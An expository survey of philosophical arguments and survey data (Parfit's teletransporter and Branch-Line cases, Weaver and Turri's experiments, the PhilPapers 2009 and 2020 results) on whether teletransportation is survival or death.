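# Survey and experimental evidence on whether people think teletransportation is survival or death

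## The teletransporter case and the terms needed to discuss it

Teletransportation, in philosophy, is an imaginary form of travel. A machine scans a person and destroys the body, and a second machine somewhere else uses the scan to build an exact replica out of different matter. The replica seems to remember the traveller's whole life and believes it is the traveller. Philosophers use the case to test theories of personal identity over time, which try to say what it takes for a person to continue to exist. They disagree about whether the traveller arrives or dies. Experimenters have put several versions of the story to members of the public, who also disagree. The disagreement also matters to anyone who hopes to use human judgments to teach a machine what killing is.

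### Parfit's story

The best-known version, told in the first person, is in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. The narrator has been to Mars before, but only by spaceship. This time, when he presses a button in a cubicle on Earth, a scanner will record the exact state of every cell in his brain and body while destroying both. The record will travel to Mars by radio in three minutes, and a machine there will use new matter to make a brain and body exactly like his. He expects to lose consciousness and wake what seems a moment later, though about an hour will have passed. He hesitates, then remembers that his wife has often made the trip and there is nothing wrong with her. He presses the button and wakes in a different cubicle, with even the cut from that morning's shave still on his lip.

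The new matter is an important detail because someone who doesn't count being copied as survival might still count being reassembled, much as a watch is the same watch after a repairer takes it apart and puts it back together. Edmonds, in *Thought experiment 12*, notes that *Star Trek* fans disagree about whether the transporter on the *Enterprise* takes Captain Kirk's molecules apart and reassembles them on the planet below, or scans him and makes a copy. Parfit's machine sends only information, so it cannot be reassembling the traveller's original matter.

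Several years and many trips later, the narrator presses the green button and stays awake. He complains that the machine has failed, but the attendant explains that a New Scanner now records a traveller's blueprint without destroying the brain and body. If he waits an hour, he can talk to himself on Mars by intercom. A man in a white coat then takes him aside and tells him that the New Scanner seems to damage the hearts of the people it scans. He will be quite healthy on Mars, the man says, but on Earth he should expect cardiac failure within days. When the narrator talks to the man on Mars, that man tries to console him with the same thoughts the narrator had recently offered a dying friend, and the narrator finds little comfort in them. The man on Mars loves the narrator's wife, will care for his children and will finish his book.

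Parfit calls the early trips Simple Teletransportation and the last one the Branch-Line Case. He calls the man on Mars his Replica, a label that Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, consider somewhat tendentious. The label need not prejudge whether he is the traveller if it only means whoever steps out of the receiving machine.

The man on Mars comes into being in the same way on every trip. Yet it is easy to believe that he is the narrator after the early trips, and it seems clear that he is not after the last one, because he feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, builds an argument on this contrast. His main subject is the copying of a brain into a computer, but he holds that a parallel argument applies to teletransportation. The argument is that if the copy is someone else when the original lives on, destroying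 the original should not turn the copy into the original. One reply is that a person continues as whichever later candidate is most closely related to them, so the replica is the traveller only when nobody on Earth is more closely related to the traveller. The drawback of this reply is that whether the man on Mars is the traveller then depends on what happened to someone else on Earth.

### One and the same, or exactly alike

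Parfit distinguishes two relations that are both called identity. Numerical identity is being one and the same individual. Similarity is being alike, and Parfit calls exact similarity "qualitative identity". He uses the example of two white billiard balls, which can be exactly alike and still be two balls. If one of them is painted red, it is no longer exactly like its former self, but it is still the same ball.

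The teletransporter guarantees similarity but leaves numerical identity open, and evidence gathered after the trip does little to settle the question. The narrator takes comfort from his wife's good health, but a healthy, cheerful woman with her memories would have stepped out of the machine whether or not his wife survived the first trip. The replica's own conviction that it is the original traveler is no better as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a duplicating machine with two indistinguishable boxes. A person steps into one and briefly loses consciousness, and then two people wake up, one in each box, with the same apparent memories and the same view of their surroundings. Each believes, for the same reasons, that he or she is the one who stepped in, but only one of them is right.

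### Psychological, biological and further-fact views

Because observation helps so little, how people judge the case tends to depend on their view of what it is for a person to continue to exist. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, polled professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020. Its *Survey questions* lists three answers on personal identity without defining them.

On the psychological view, a person continues to exist as whoever inherits their memories, beliefs, intentions and character, as long as only one person does. In *Personal Identity*, Shoemaker and Tobia write that X is the same person as Y if and only if X is uniquely psychologically continuous with Y.

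On the biological view, a person is a living organism and exists for exactly as long as that organism does. A person who lost every memory would still exist, and another organism with a copy of those memories would be a different person.

On the further-fact view, being the same person is something beyond continuity of body, mind or both. Some who take this view believe in a soul or another separately existing thing, but others do not.

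Parfit's book defines "psychologically continuous" in terms of direct connections, which hold when someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention or keeps an earlier belief. Two people (or one person at two times) are strongly connected if the number of direct connections over a day is at least half the number that holds, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A man may remember almost nothing of a given day twenty years ago and still be continuous with himself then, because he is strongly connected to himself from each day to the next. Parfit needs the chain because numerical identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), while strong connection is not.

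Whether the psychological view counts teletransportation as survival depends largely on what must cause the psychological continuity. If it must have its normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain, then the replica is not the traveller. If any reliable cause will do, the replica is the traveller, because the scanner is unusual but reliable. The biological view points towards death, and so does what Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, which requires enough of the brain, rather than the whole organism, to continue to exist. On the further-fact view, the description of the machine leaves the question open because it does not mention the extra fact. Disbelief in souls does not settle the question either. Parfit points out that someone who thinks every mental event is physical can consistently hold that the replica is the traveller.

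The word "uniquely" in Shoemaker and Tobia's rule deals with branching, where one person is followed by two candidates for being that person. The man on Earth and the man on Mars are both continuous with the narrator who entered the cubicle. If both were numerically identical with him, they would be identical with each other, and they plainly seem to be two. Many psychological theorists therefore require that continuity not branch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an odd result of this requirement. If copying a brain state into another brain counts as continuity, making such a copy would end the original person's existence, even if it did no physical harm.

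### Sameness, survival and killing

An experimenter could ask at least three different questions about the case. Is the replica the same person as the traveller? Did the traveller survive? Was anyone killed? It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Sameness here should mean numerical identity. But in everyday English, people say "he is not the same person since the accident" to mean that his character has changed, while assuming that he is still the man who had the accident. A participant who agrees that the replica is "the same person" may therefore mean only that the replica has the traveller's personality.

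If the replica on Mars is alive and is numerically identical to the traveller, then the traveller is alive. But survival does not guarantee identity with the replica, because the narrator can still be alive on Earth for a few days after using the New Scanner, whether or not the replica is the narrator. Some philosophers also use "survive" more loosely. Parfit argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, even for someone who denies that the replica is the traveller. Chalmers explains that, for Parfit, what matters is a special relation between earlier and later people, which one might call survival and which can hold without numerical identity.

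Killing requires a death and someone or something that causes it. A person judging the case may also want to know whether the traveller consented and what the operator believed would happen. The PhilPapers survey offered philosophers the options "survival" and "death", so a philosopher who chose "death" did not say whether anyone killed the traveller.

Suppose that a reader considers the Branch-Line Case a week after the scan, when the man on Earth has died of heart failure. She might say that the man on Mars is not the person who entered the cubicle, because he and the man on Earth could talk over an intercom and so were two people. She might also say that the traveller survived in the way she thinks worth caring about, since someone on Mars has his memories and intentions and is finishing his book. And she might say that the machine killed the man on Earth by ruining his heart. These answers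 are consistent, given what she means by "survive". They also leave open whether she thinks the older scanner killed the traveller, since it destroyed a living body at his own request and left nobody behind on Earth.

### How researchers collect judgments

Philosophers use the word "intuition" for a person's verdict on such a case, meaning how the case strikes them before they work out an answer from a theory. Parfit thought that cases like his arouse strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves, not our words. The philosopher W. V. Quine, whom Parfit quotes, doubted that words have any settled use in circumstances so far from those in which they arose. Weaver and Turri describe a related complaint, that anyone who wants to know what makes a wolf a wolf should consult biology instead of inventing stories. Some philosophers reply that they want to know what people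 believe about persons and which criteria people actually use. For that purpose, an intuition is evidence about the person who has it, and an experiment is a reasonable way to collect it.

Studies usually use a vignette, a short story that participants read before they answer. In their first experiment, Weaver and Turri recruited 100 US residents online and paid each $0.40 for about three minutes' work. Everyone read about Derek, who has a teletransporter in his house on Earth. In one version, he wants to visit his wife on Venus, and a figure steps out of the machine in her apartment and she greets him happily. In the other, he also wants to visit his mother on Mars, and a figure steps out in each apartment. In both versions, Derek's house on Earth is empty afterwards.

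Each participant read only one version, assigned at random. This makes it unlikely that the two groups differ much in age, temperament or taste for science fiction, so the experimenters can attribute a large difference in answers to the difference between the stories. They also try to keep the stories otherwise alike. In the version with one figure, for example, Derek's mother happily greets a delivery person, so she has a visitor in both versions.

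Participants then had to choose the best of four descriptions of the ending: Derek hugged his wife but someone else hugged his mother, the reverse, someone else hugged both, or Derek hugged both. On a second screen, they said where Derek was at the end by ticking every answer that applied from Venus, Earth, Mars and nowhere. Those who had read about two figures also rated a statement that both women hugged Derek, "the same person who was just on Earth", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

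A forced choice produces clean percentages but treats a hesitant answer like a confident one. A scale records how strongly people agree, but an average near the middle could come from mild opinions or from two opposed groups, so the spread of answers matters as much as the mean. Wording can also push people towards an answer. For example, if the traveller's wife happily greets whoever steps out of the machine, the story implies that the traveller survived. Psychologists call it a framing effect when answers change because of how a story presents a case rather than what happens in it. Weaver and Turri ran a further experiment to check whether their result depended on such social cues.

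PhilPapers used no vignette. Its full question was "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?", so respondents had to know the story already. The format was looser than a forced choice. According to PhilPapers (2020), philosophers in the 2009 survey could "accept" or "lean toward" an option, or answer that the question was too unclear, that there was no fact of the matter or that they were undecided. David Bourget and David Chalmers, who ran the survey, still received complaints about the options in 2020, and in *Editors' thoughts* they concede that the answers offered across the survey were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

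## Four readings of the divided answers

People who disagree about the teletransporter may still share one idea of what a person is, which some of them have misapplied. On the mind reading, the shared idea is that a person goes where their mind goes, so those who answer "death" are mistaken. On the body reading, a person goes where their body or brain goes, so those who answer "survival" are mistaken. On the pluralist reading, most people have more than one standard, and the question doesn't specify which to use. On the sceptical reading, the case is so remote from ordinary life that the answers aren't evidence of any standard. Most of the philosophers who supply the arguments for these readings wanted to know what persons are, and weren't trying to explain survey results. But they often appeal to what anyone would say about a case, which can be checked with a survey.

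### The mind reading

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke imagined that a prince's soul, carrying the prince's consciousness of his past life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* (Wagner, 2022) quotes Locke's verdict that "everyone sees" the person in the cobbler's body would be the same person as the prince, "accountable only for the prince's actions".

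Locke thought that consciousness, not the soul, made this man the prince. As Shoemaker and Tobia explain, he distinguished the person from both the human animal and the soul, and used "person" for whatever can deserve punishment or reward. He was thinking of the Last Judgment, when God could justly punish someone for a crime only if that person was conscious of having committed it, whatever body or soul he had by then. On this account, anything that brought the prince's consciousness into the cobbler's body would make that man the prince, and it is hard to see why a radio signal could not do it.

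Modern versions usually replace the soul with the brain. Suppose surgeons swap the brains of two people, one of whom owns a house and has lent a friend money. Shoemaker and Tobia think that, intuitively, whoever now has the lender's brain owns the house and should be repaid, because that brain supports the lender's memories, intentions and character. But if the brain matters only because it carries these things, a scanner and a transmitter that carry them equally well should be enough. Parfit defends this step by comparing it with artificial eyes. A blind patient might receive lenses and a microcomputer that send the right signals along her optic nerve. Parfit argues that what she has is just as good as seeing, even if she doesn't really see because her experiences lack their normal cause.

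Bishop Joseph Butler argued that memory cannot make anyone the same person over time because it presupposes that they are the same person. If people can remember only their own experiences, the replica remembers the traveller's childhood only if he is already the traveller. Parfit replies by defining "quasi-memory". A person quasi-remembers an experience if they seem to remember having it, someone did have it, and the apparent memory depends on it in the right kind of way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, and Paul confirms that he saw it. She has learned what it was like to be Paul that day without becoming him. A few copied memories are not enough for that, but overlapping chains of a great many could help to make a single life, and nobody has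 to decide beforehand whose memories they are.

Parfit thought that imaginary cases reveal beliefs we already apply to ordinary lives. On this view, a reader who finds it obvious that the prince goes where his mind goes already uses that criterion every day. She does not notice because minds and bodies never separate in her experience. But Parfit's view also complicates the reading that people think a person goes where the mind goes. In *A Response* (1987), he holds that most of us have strong but false beliefs about our own identity. One is that any future person must be either wholly me or not me at all. Psychological continuity cannot guarantee this, because it comes in degrees.

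### The body reading

According to what Parfit calls the standard view of physical objects, a ball today is the same ball as one last year only if a continuous path through space and time connects them. There must be a ball at every point on the path, and each stage must partly cause the next. No such path connects the traveller's body on Earth to the one on Mars, because only a radio signal passes between them.

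A wooden ship can stay the same ship while its crew replaces every plank over fifty years, and most of the cells in a human body are replaced too. New matter seems not to be a problem as long as the thing keeps existing throughout. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, describes a patient whose brain cells all have a defect that will eventually kill him. Surgeons could replace a hundredth of his brain in each of a hundred operations, or they could remove all of the old parts before inserting any new ones. He would end up with the same new cells either way. If a person lasts only as long as his brain, he survives the gradual replacement but dies if the old parts are all removed first. This would explain why someone who is untroubled by losing cells every day might still refuse to enter the teletransporter. Parfit doubts that such a small difference in the order of removing and inserting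 can matter, but his doubt is about how bad the patient's death would be and does not show that he survives.

The biological view has its own argument, which the philosopher Eric Olson has defended most strongly. The human animal in your chair has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. You are also thinking in your chair. If you are not the animal, two thinkers are sitting there with the same thoughts, which Shoemaker and Tobia call "quite absurd". The simplest way to avoid this conclusion is to say that you are the animal, in which case the scanner destroys you when it destroys the animal.

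In another version of the trip, the scanner leaves the traveller alive. Parfit says that since the traveller can talk to his replica, it seems clear that the replica is someone else, and he later adds that this may shake a person's belief that the ordinary trip is survival. He also imagines that the traveller thinks "Snow is falling" just before pressing the button. The replica wakes on Mars, seems to remember thinking this a moment ago, and concludes that it must be cold. He believes he had both thoughts, but he had only the second. A supporter of the body reading can say that the replica makes this mistake on every trip, and that we notice it only when the traveller is still alive. This won't persuade psychological theorists who rule out branching, because they already agree that the replica is someone else when the traveller lives on.

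Brain swaps are harder for the biological view, because it implies that the lender's house stays with his old body. Olson accepts that ownership and responsibility seem to follow psychology, but he denies that they follow numerical identity. This protects his view of what we are. It also means that someone could consistently think that the replica should repay the traveller's debts and that the traveller is dead.

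### The pluralist reading

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), several practices seem to depend on personal identity, including holding someone responsible for a past action and caring specially about one's own future. The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that such practices do not all depend on the same relation. In *How Many of Us are There?*, Tierney, Howard and colleagues use his cases to argue that ordinary people have at least two criteria of identity.

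In one case, a brain injury radically changes a woman's psychology, but other people still treat her as the owner of her car, her husband's wife and her parents' daughter. In another, somebody breaks Johann's wrist, and Johann then enters a fugue state and becomes, psychologically, someone quite different, whom Shoemaker calls Sebastian. Healing Sebastian's wrist still seems to compensate for the injury, which suggests that compensation can follow the body. It can also follow the mind. If a child's whole psychology moved into a new body and the old body were destroyed, her mother would presumably treat the child in the new body as her own, and anyone who had traumatised the child before the move could still make it up to her afterwards. This last case is close to teletransportation.

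Bernard Williams had already described one operation in two ways that seem to call for opposite verdicts. The philosopher Theodore Sider suggests that ordinary thought contains two concepts of a lasting person, neither of which takes priority. A woman whose husband has used the teletransporter might welcome the replica home and expect him to keep her husband's promises. She might also believe that her husband died when she thinks about the body the scanner destroyed. If a survey offered her only "survival" and "death", her answer would depend on which thought came to her first.

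Shoemaker himself rejects pluralism about identity as incoherent, because it could imply that he both is and is not identical with some past individual. He explains the practices by ownership: an agent is responsible for an act because the act is hers. Tierney and colleagues reply that an act is hers partly because she is the one who did it. If Jones was not one of the bank robbers, the robbery was not his. Tierney and colleagues avoid the contradiction by saying which relation they mean, since someone can be biologically continuous with an earlier person without being psychologically continuous with them. Cleeveley (2024) places the ambiguity in the word "I", which can refer to a human animal or to a person in Locke's sense, and holds that only the person would survive the teleporter. People's use of two criteria could explain the survey answers even if using both were a mistake.

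Marya Schechtman objects that we do not relate to other people in this divided way. The son she feeds and comforts is the same person she tells off and teaches. Shoemaker and Tobia answer that particular concerns often depend on just one feature. In the dentist's chair, for example, I care whether the pain will go on, and that concern doesn't depend on my character or social standing. Schechtman may well be right about ordinary life, but a son's body and mind stay together there, so she cannot learn from it what she would think if they were separated.

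Parfit thinks many people accept on reflection that a person's existence involves only a body and a series of mental and physical events, but still feel that there must be some further fact about whether they will wake up. He suspects that this conflict, rather than pluralism's two standards with separate uses, explains the divided answers. Both explanations can account for inconsistent answers after the fact, so pluralism can be tested only if its supporters say in advance which concern goes with which standard.

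### The sceptical reading

In *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?*, Meier (2022) judges thought experiments by the standards of laboratory experiments. An experiment should be objective (only the factor under study affects the result), reliable (repeating it gives the same result) and valid (it measures what it is meant to measure).

Meier points out that the teletransporter story changes many facts about the world, though it appears to change only one. An operator could store a traveller's blueprint and send it a hundred years later, so people could travel into the future. Parents could step out younger than their own children. It is also unclear what would count as dying in such a world. Perhaps nobody would be dead until someone deleted the last copy of their blueprint. A reader's verdict could be a response to any of these changes. Readers also use their own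 background beliefs to fill in what the story leaves out, often without realising it, so two people who disagree may have imagined different worlds. Meier concludes that the case is neither objective nor reliable, and therefore not valid, and he doesn't think surveys can fix these problems.

Surveys can partly solve this problem by randomly assigning people to different stories, so that the groups have similar background beliefs. A detail in a story may still have affected the answers only by changing what people imagined.

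Wagner gives a different reason for doubt. People formed the concept of a person in a world where nobody splits in two, and they would have formed a different one if people did split. He doesn't object to cases that respect the facts about actual people, such as Thomas Reid's story of an officer who remembers being flogged as a boy. As an old general, the man remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. The story counts against a simple memory theory because such a life is possible. Wagner lists Kathleen Wilkes (1988) and Tamar Gendler among the philosophers who are wary of cases that depart from the facts about actual people.

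The usual reply is that the cases are meant to show, in Parfit's words, "not what the truth is, but what we believe". Parfit points out that if we had no beliefs about such cases, we wouldn't react to them, and many of us do. Meier answers that whether we would survive a procedure depends on facts about brains and bodies, not on what we believe. This doesn't undermine a survey meant only to find out how people judge. He also argues that beliefs depend largely on what is actually the case, and that wide disagreement about remote cases shows that we often don't know what to believe. This second argument is a more serious problem for surveys, because participants can choose an answer even if they have no settled belief.

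Parfit has a different doubt about the disagreement. He thinks that once we know everything that happens to the traveller's body and mind, whether the replica is the traveller is only a question about how to describe what happened. He remarks that "kill" is such a powerful word that many people think it important whether stopping the heart of an irreversibly unconscious patient counts as killing. Two people could likewise agree about every event in the cubicle and disagree only about whether to call it killing.

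### What each reading predicts

The predictions below concern how people answer, and some need an extra assumption. Experts' answers are evidence of the ordinary concept only if they do not simply follow from the experts' theories. On the mind reading, the effect of a second replica depends on whether people think a person can continue as two. Answers about duties are a weak test of the body reading, because someone who agrees with Olson could say the traveller is dead and the replica inherits his obligations.

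| | Mind reading | Body reading | Pluralist reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Most experts choose survival | Most experts choose death | Experts stay divided unless the question says what is at stake | Experts stay divided, and many decline to answer |
| A second replica | Fewer people say the traveller survives, or they say he is in both places | No change, since neither replica is the traveller | The effect depends on which concern the story raises | Answers change with incidental details of the story |
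| Loss of memory | Many people say the person is gone, especially if character goes too | The person remains as long as the body or brain lives | It matters for responsibility but much less for future pain or family ties | The effect differs from one story to another |
| Changes of wording | Little effect if the events are the same | Little effect if the events are the same | A large effect when the wording changes what is at stake | Large effects even from trivial changes |
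| Duties owed to the replica | The same as those owed to the traveller | Only those owed to any new person | Some carry over and others do not | No stable pattern |

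## How professional philosophers answer

Most experts should say that the traveller survives if the mind reading is right, and that he dies if the body reading is right. The best evidence of what they say comes from the PhilPapers Surveys of 2009 and 2020. Neither answer won a majority in either year, and the more popular answer depended on which respondents the organisers counted.

### The 2020 result

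The organisers of the 2020 survey invited 7,685 philosophers to take it online in October and November of that year, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, they invited the permanent and tenure-track staff of philosophy departments with at least four members. In other countries, they invited only philosophers who had published in English. Four in five respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments and to which Parfit belonged. The results are therefore a poor guide to what philosophers in other traditions think.

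Every participant saw the teletransporter question, which was worded simply as "survival or death". Of those who answered, 631 (40.1%) accepted or leaned towards death, 555 (35.2%) accepted or leaned towards survival, and 390 (24.8%) gave some other response. These percentages exclude about 210 people who skipped the question or said they didn't know the issue well enough.

Death is ahead by 76 answers, or about 4.8 percentage points. If the roughly 1,575 people counted in the percentages were a random sample, the standard error of the gap would be √[(0.401 + 0.352 − 0.048²) / 1,575], or about 2.2 points. Two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 9 points. Chance alone probably didn't produce the lead, but the true gap could be close to zero.

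That calculation also makes the survey look more reliable than it is, because more than three quarters of the invited philosophers didn't complete it. If philosophers who consider thought experiments about travel to Mars a waste of time were less likely to finish and more likely to think that destroying the body kills the person, the real lead for death would be larger than 4.8 points. If they tended to favour survival instead, the real lead would be smaller, or survival might even be ahead.

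The organisers could correct for two kinds of self-selection, by gender and by field. They estimated the gender of the people they had invited from first names, and their fields from their publications. The share of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology (roughly, what there is and how we know about it) was about one and a half times as large among respondents as among the people invited. The shares of women and of historians of philosophy were each only about three quarters as large among respondents. The organisers then gave more weight to respondents from groups that had answered less often.

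For this correction they used a different base, which included people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue. On that base, the correction lowered the share answering death from 35.4% to 33.7% and the share answering survival from 31.1% to 30.1%, so death's lead shrank from 4.3 points to 3.6. Both shares fell because the respondents whose answers were given more weight were more likely than average to choose neither. The correction cannot account for reasons for not taking part that are unrelated to gender or field, such as a dislike of thought experiments.

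### What the other answers were

A quarter of the respondents gave an "other" answer, but possibly few of them rejected the question. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) breaks down the answers to the 2009 survey, which 931 of the 1,972 regular staff at 99 leading departments completed. In that survey, 36.2% chose survival, 31.1% chose death and 32.7% chose neither. The last group included people who skipped the question and people who didn't know the issue.

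| Response in 2009 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Accept survival | 13.5% |
| Lean towards survival | 22.7% |
| Accept death | 17.4% |
| Lean towards death | 13.7% |
| Insufficiently familiar with the issue | 9.2% |
| Agnostic or undecided | 8.6% |
| There is no fact of the matter | 6.0% |
| The question is too unclear to answer | 3.7% |
| Skipped | 2.0% |
| All remaining responses | 3.2% |

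Excluding people who skipped the question or weren't familiar with the issue, the "other" share in 2009 was about 24%, almost the same as in 2020. The largest group within it was undecided. Only about one in ten of all respondents said the question was unclear or had no answer.

The 2009 survey also recorded how sure respondents were. Survival was ahead overall, but death was ahead among those who accepted an answer outright. More than half of the respondents who chose death accepted it outright, compared with little more than a third of those who chose survival. One possible reason is that the Branch-Line Case is awkward for philosophers who choose survival but not for those who choose death.

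### From 2009 to 2020

The 2009 survey covered far fewer departments than the 2020 one, so the headline results of the two years aren't comparable. To measure change, the organisers picked 100 departments from the 2020 survey that met similar criteria to the original 99. Of the 2,407 philosophers invited from these departments, 648 completed the survey. The organisers also looked separately at members of the 2009 target group who answered in both years. The percentages in the table below include people who skipped the question or weren't familiar with it.

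| Respondents | Survival | Death | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable departments, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Comparable departments, 2020 | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| Same people, 2009 | 39.5% | 32.9% | 27.6% |
| Same people, 2020 | 35.9% | 33.8% | 30.3% |
| Whole 2020 sample | 31.1% | 35.4% | 33.5% |

Survival still narrowly leads in the comparable departments, while death leads in the wider sample. Fewer than half of the philosophers in each group answered that the teletransporter kills you.

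PhilPapers measures changes in opinion by "swing", which for two answers is half the change in the gap between them. In the comparable departments, survival's lead fell from 5.1 points to 1.7, a swing of 1.7 points towards death. Among people surveyed both times, the swing was 2.2 points. Both swings are small. With 648 respondents, the margin of error on the gap between two answers is about 6.5 points either way, so survival's remaining lead and the rise in the share answering "death" could both easily be due to chance.

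In 2009, younger philosophers were slightly more likely to choose survival (the correlation with year of birth was 0.136, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). If this were a difference between generations, the share choosing survival should have grown as older philosophers retired, but it barely changed in the comparable departments. Perhaps people become less likely to choose survival as they age. Those who answered twice chose it less often the second time, eleven years later, though many who stopped choosing it seem to have chosen neither survival nor death.

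Survival is about five points less popular in the whole sample than in the leading departments, while death is only about one point more popular. The leading departments have a higher proportion of UK-based and analytic philosophers and a lower proportion of theists. In 2009, philosophers working in the UK or Australasia were more likely to choose survival and those working in the United States were more likely to choose death, but these correlations were all around 0.1 or below. The lower proportion of theists might also contribute, since a philosopher who believes in souls may doubt that a scanner could capture everything that matters, but it is hard to tell from these figures which difference is responsible.

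### Theories of identity and answers to the case

In 2020, 705 respondents (43.7%) supported the psychological view of personal identity, making it the most popular theory. The biological view had 308 supporters (19.1%), the further-fact view had 240 (14.9%), and 429 respondents (26.6%) gave other answers. From these figures, one would naturally expect survival to be well ahead on the teletransporter question.

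The totals rule out a simple match between philosophers' theories of personal identity and their verdicts on teletransportation. At least 150 supporters of the psychological view did not choose survival, even if all 555 philosophers who chose survival favoured that view. Of the 631 who chose death, at least 83 favoured neither the biological nor the further-fact view. These are the smallest numbers the totals allow, so the real ones are probably higher.

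The psychological view and survival are still clearly connected. Bourget and Chalmers scored each 2009 answer from −2 (accepting a rival view) to 2 (accepting the view itself) and found a correlation of 0.375 between the two. This was the tenth highest correlation between any two views in that survey, but it allows for many exceptions. For comparison, a correlation of about 0.2 between two other views in the survey came from a difference between 70% and 52%.

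Someone can consistently hold the psychological view and answer "death". She may think survival requires psychological continuity with its normal cause, which the term "psychological view" doesn't rule out.

Another supporter of the view may deny that his survival could depend on whether someone switched on a second receiver in another city. Two replicas could not both be him, so he concludes that even a single replica is someone else. He can still apply the view to ordinary lives, in which nobody is copied.

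In 2009, two thirds of the psychological view's supporters only leaned towards it. A philosopher who leans towards a theory may well accept it for everyday purposes while doubting its implication that the traveller survives teletransportation. Philosophers who answer "death" would also not always refuse to use the machine. Someone persuaded by Parfit could hold that the traveller strictly speaking dies, but that this is about as good as surviving.

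The survey had no separate option for the view that a person lasts as long as enough of their brain does. Someone who held it could reasonably have chosen the psychological view, because the brain carries the mind, or the biological view, because the brain is part of a living body. The 19.1% who chose the biological view therefore probably do not include everyone who thinks some bodily continuity is necessary, which makes the personal-identity results hard to use as a test of the body reading.

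### Mind uploading

In 2020, PhilPapers added a question about mind uploading, explained as "brain replaced by digital emulation" (a computer program that reproduces the workings of the brain). This time, death was clearly the more common answer, with 551 responses (54.2%) to 279 (27.5%) for survival. Another 18.4% gave other answers.

The organisers gave this question to a random sixth of respondents, and others saw it only if they volunteered for extra questions. Volunteers, who may be unusually keen on puzzles like this, do not explain the lead for death. Among respondents assigned the question, 51.7% chose death and 24.7% chose survival, compared with 49.4% and 25.0% of everyone who saw it. These percentages again include people who skipped the question or weren't familiar with the issue.

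Among the 806 people who could be compared, choosing survival for one machine had a correlation of 0.65 with choosing it for the other, one of the strongest correlations in the survey. This makes sense because the original brain doesn't last through either procedure. A philosopher who thinks survival requires the same brain should answer "death" to both questions, and one who thinks it requires only the same memories and character should answer "survival" to both.

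But the share of respondents choosing death is 14 points higher for uploading than for teletransportation, so some philosophers seem to think a person could survive with a new brain made of ordinary matter but not with a digital one. One likely reason is doubt about whether a computer could be conscious. Only 39.2% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems are conscious, and those more willing to ascribe consciousness to AI systems were also more likely to choose survival for uploading (a correlation of 0.36). This doubt hardly arises for the teletransporter, because the replica has a living brain exactly like the traveller's. We therefore can't use the uploading result in place of the teletransporter result, even though the two are closely related.

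### Order, expertise and temperament

Philosophers who have just endorsed the psychological view might feel obliged to choose survival, so the order of the questions could affect their answers. In 2020 the organisers tested for this by comparing people who saw the personal-identity question first with people who saw the teletransporter question first. They tested nine pairs of questions, including this one, in addition to a well-known pair about runaway trolleys. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant order effect for any of the nine.

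Order made a large difference to the trolley pair. One question is whether to turn a trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five, and the other is whether to push a man off a bridge to stop it. The share who would turn the trolley differed by nearly 12 points depending on which question came first, so the survey could detect an effect of that size. On the sceptical reading, even trivial changes should move people's answers, and here one such change apparently did not. This test is limited, though, because a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed and professional philosophers have often made up their minds about these questions years before.

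Knowing more about the subject doesn't seem to favour either answer. The organisers compared specialists with other philosophers on every question, ignoring "other" responses, and reported no significant difference on the teletransporter. They did find one on personal identity, where 52.1% of metaphysicians favoured the psychological view, compared with 62.1% of everyone else. Bourget and Chalmers found that in 2009, 22.7% of specialists declined to choose one of the three views on personal identity, for example because they thought the question was unclear or accepted more than one view. On an average question, 15.4% of specialists declined to choose.

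Temperament might explain some of the division that theory does not. In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson repeated and extended the 2009 survey and looked for associations between professional philosophers' views and their psychological traits. If such traits influence answers about the teletransporter, two philosophers who know the same arguments could still disagree. Such an influence would be a reason to give both answers less weight, though it wouldn't show which was right.

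Bourget and Chalmers found a hint of something similar when they looked for groups of answers that tend to occur together. "Death" for the teletransporter was grouped with deontology (an approach to ethics based on duties and not only on consequences), refusing to turn the trolley, and a theory of time on which the present moment is special. They say that the two moral answers belong together naturally, but that the link with the teletransporter is "more mysterious". The group changed with the statistical method they used, so there is little support for guessing that people who are especially reluctant to cause a death are also quicker to judge that someone has died.

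### What the split is evidence of

Philosophers might be divided because they really disagree, because the question gives too little detail, or because it has no correct answer. The survey results are relevant to all three explanations, and more than one could be partly right.

Respondents' answers correlate closely with their answers about uploading and about theories of personal identity, even though the theories came up at another point in a long questionnaire. Most people who chose an answer therefore seem to have applied some standard rather than guessed. But for many of them that standard may be a theory they have defended in print, in which case they may be reporting what the theory implies rather than how the case strikes them. This makes the survey better evidence about what philosophers have concluded than about the ordinary concept of a person.

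In 2009, only 3.7% of respondents said the question was unclear, compared with 9.8% for the choice between empiricism and rationalism and 6.3% for whether the mind is physical. Bourget and Chalmers defend their brief wording, arguing that a longer description would have required more arbitrary decisions and introduced new ambiguities. They also expected people to report the results under short labels anyway.

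A respondent who fills in a gap in the question without noticing it has no reason to call the question unclear. Two philosophers could agree that the replica is a numerically different person and still choose opposite answers, because only one of them uses "survival" in Parfit's looser sense. Some of the apparent disagreement may come from this difference in usage. To find out how much, a survey would need to ask separately whether the replica is the traveller and whether the traveller has any reason to dread the trip.

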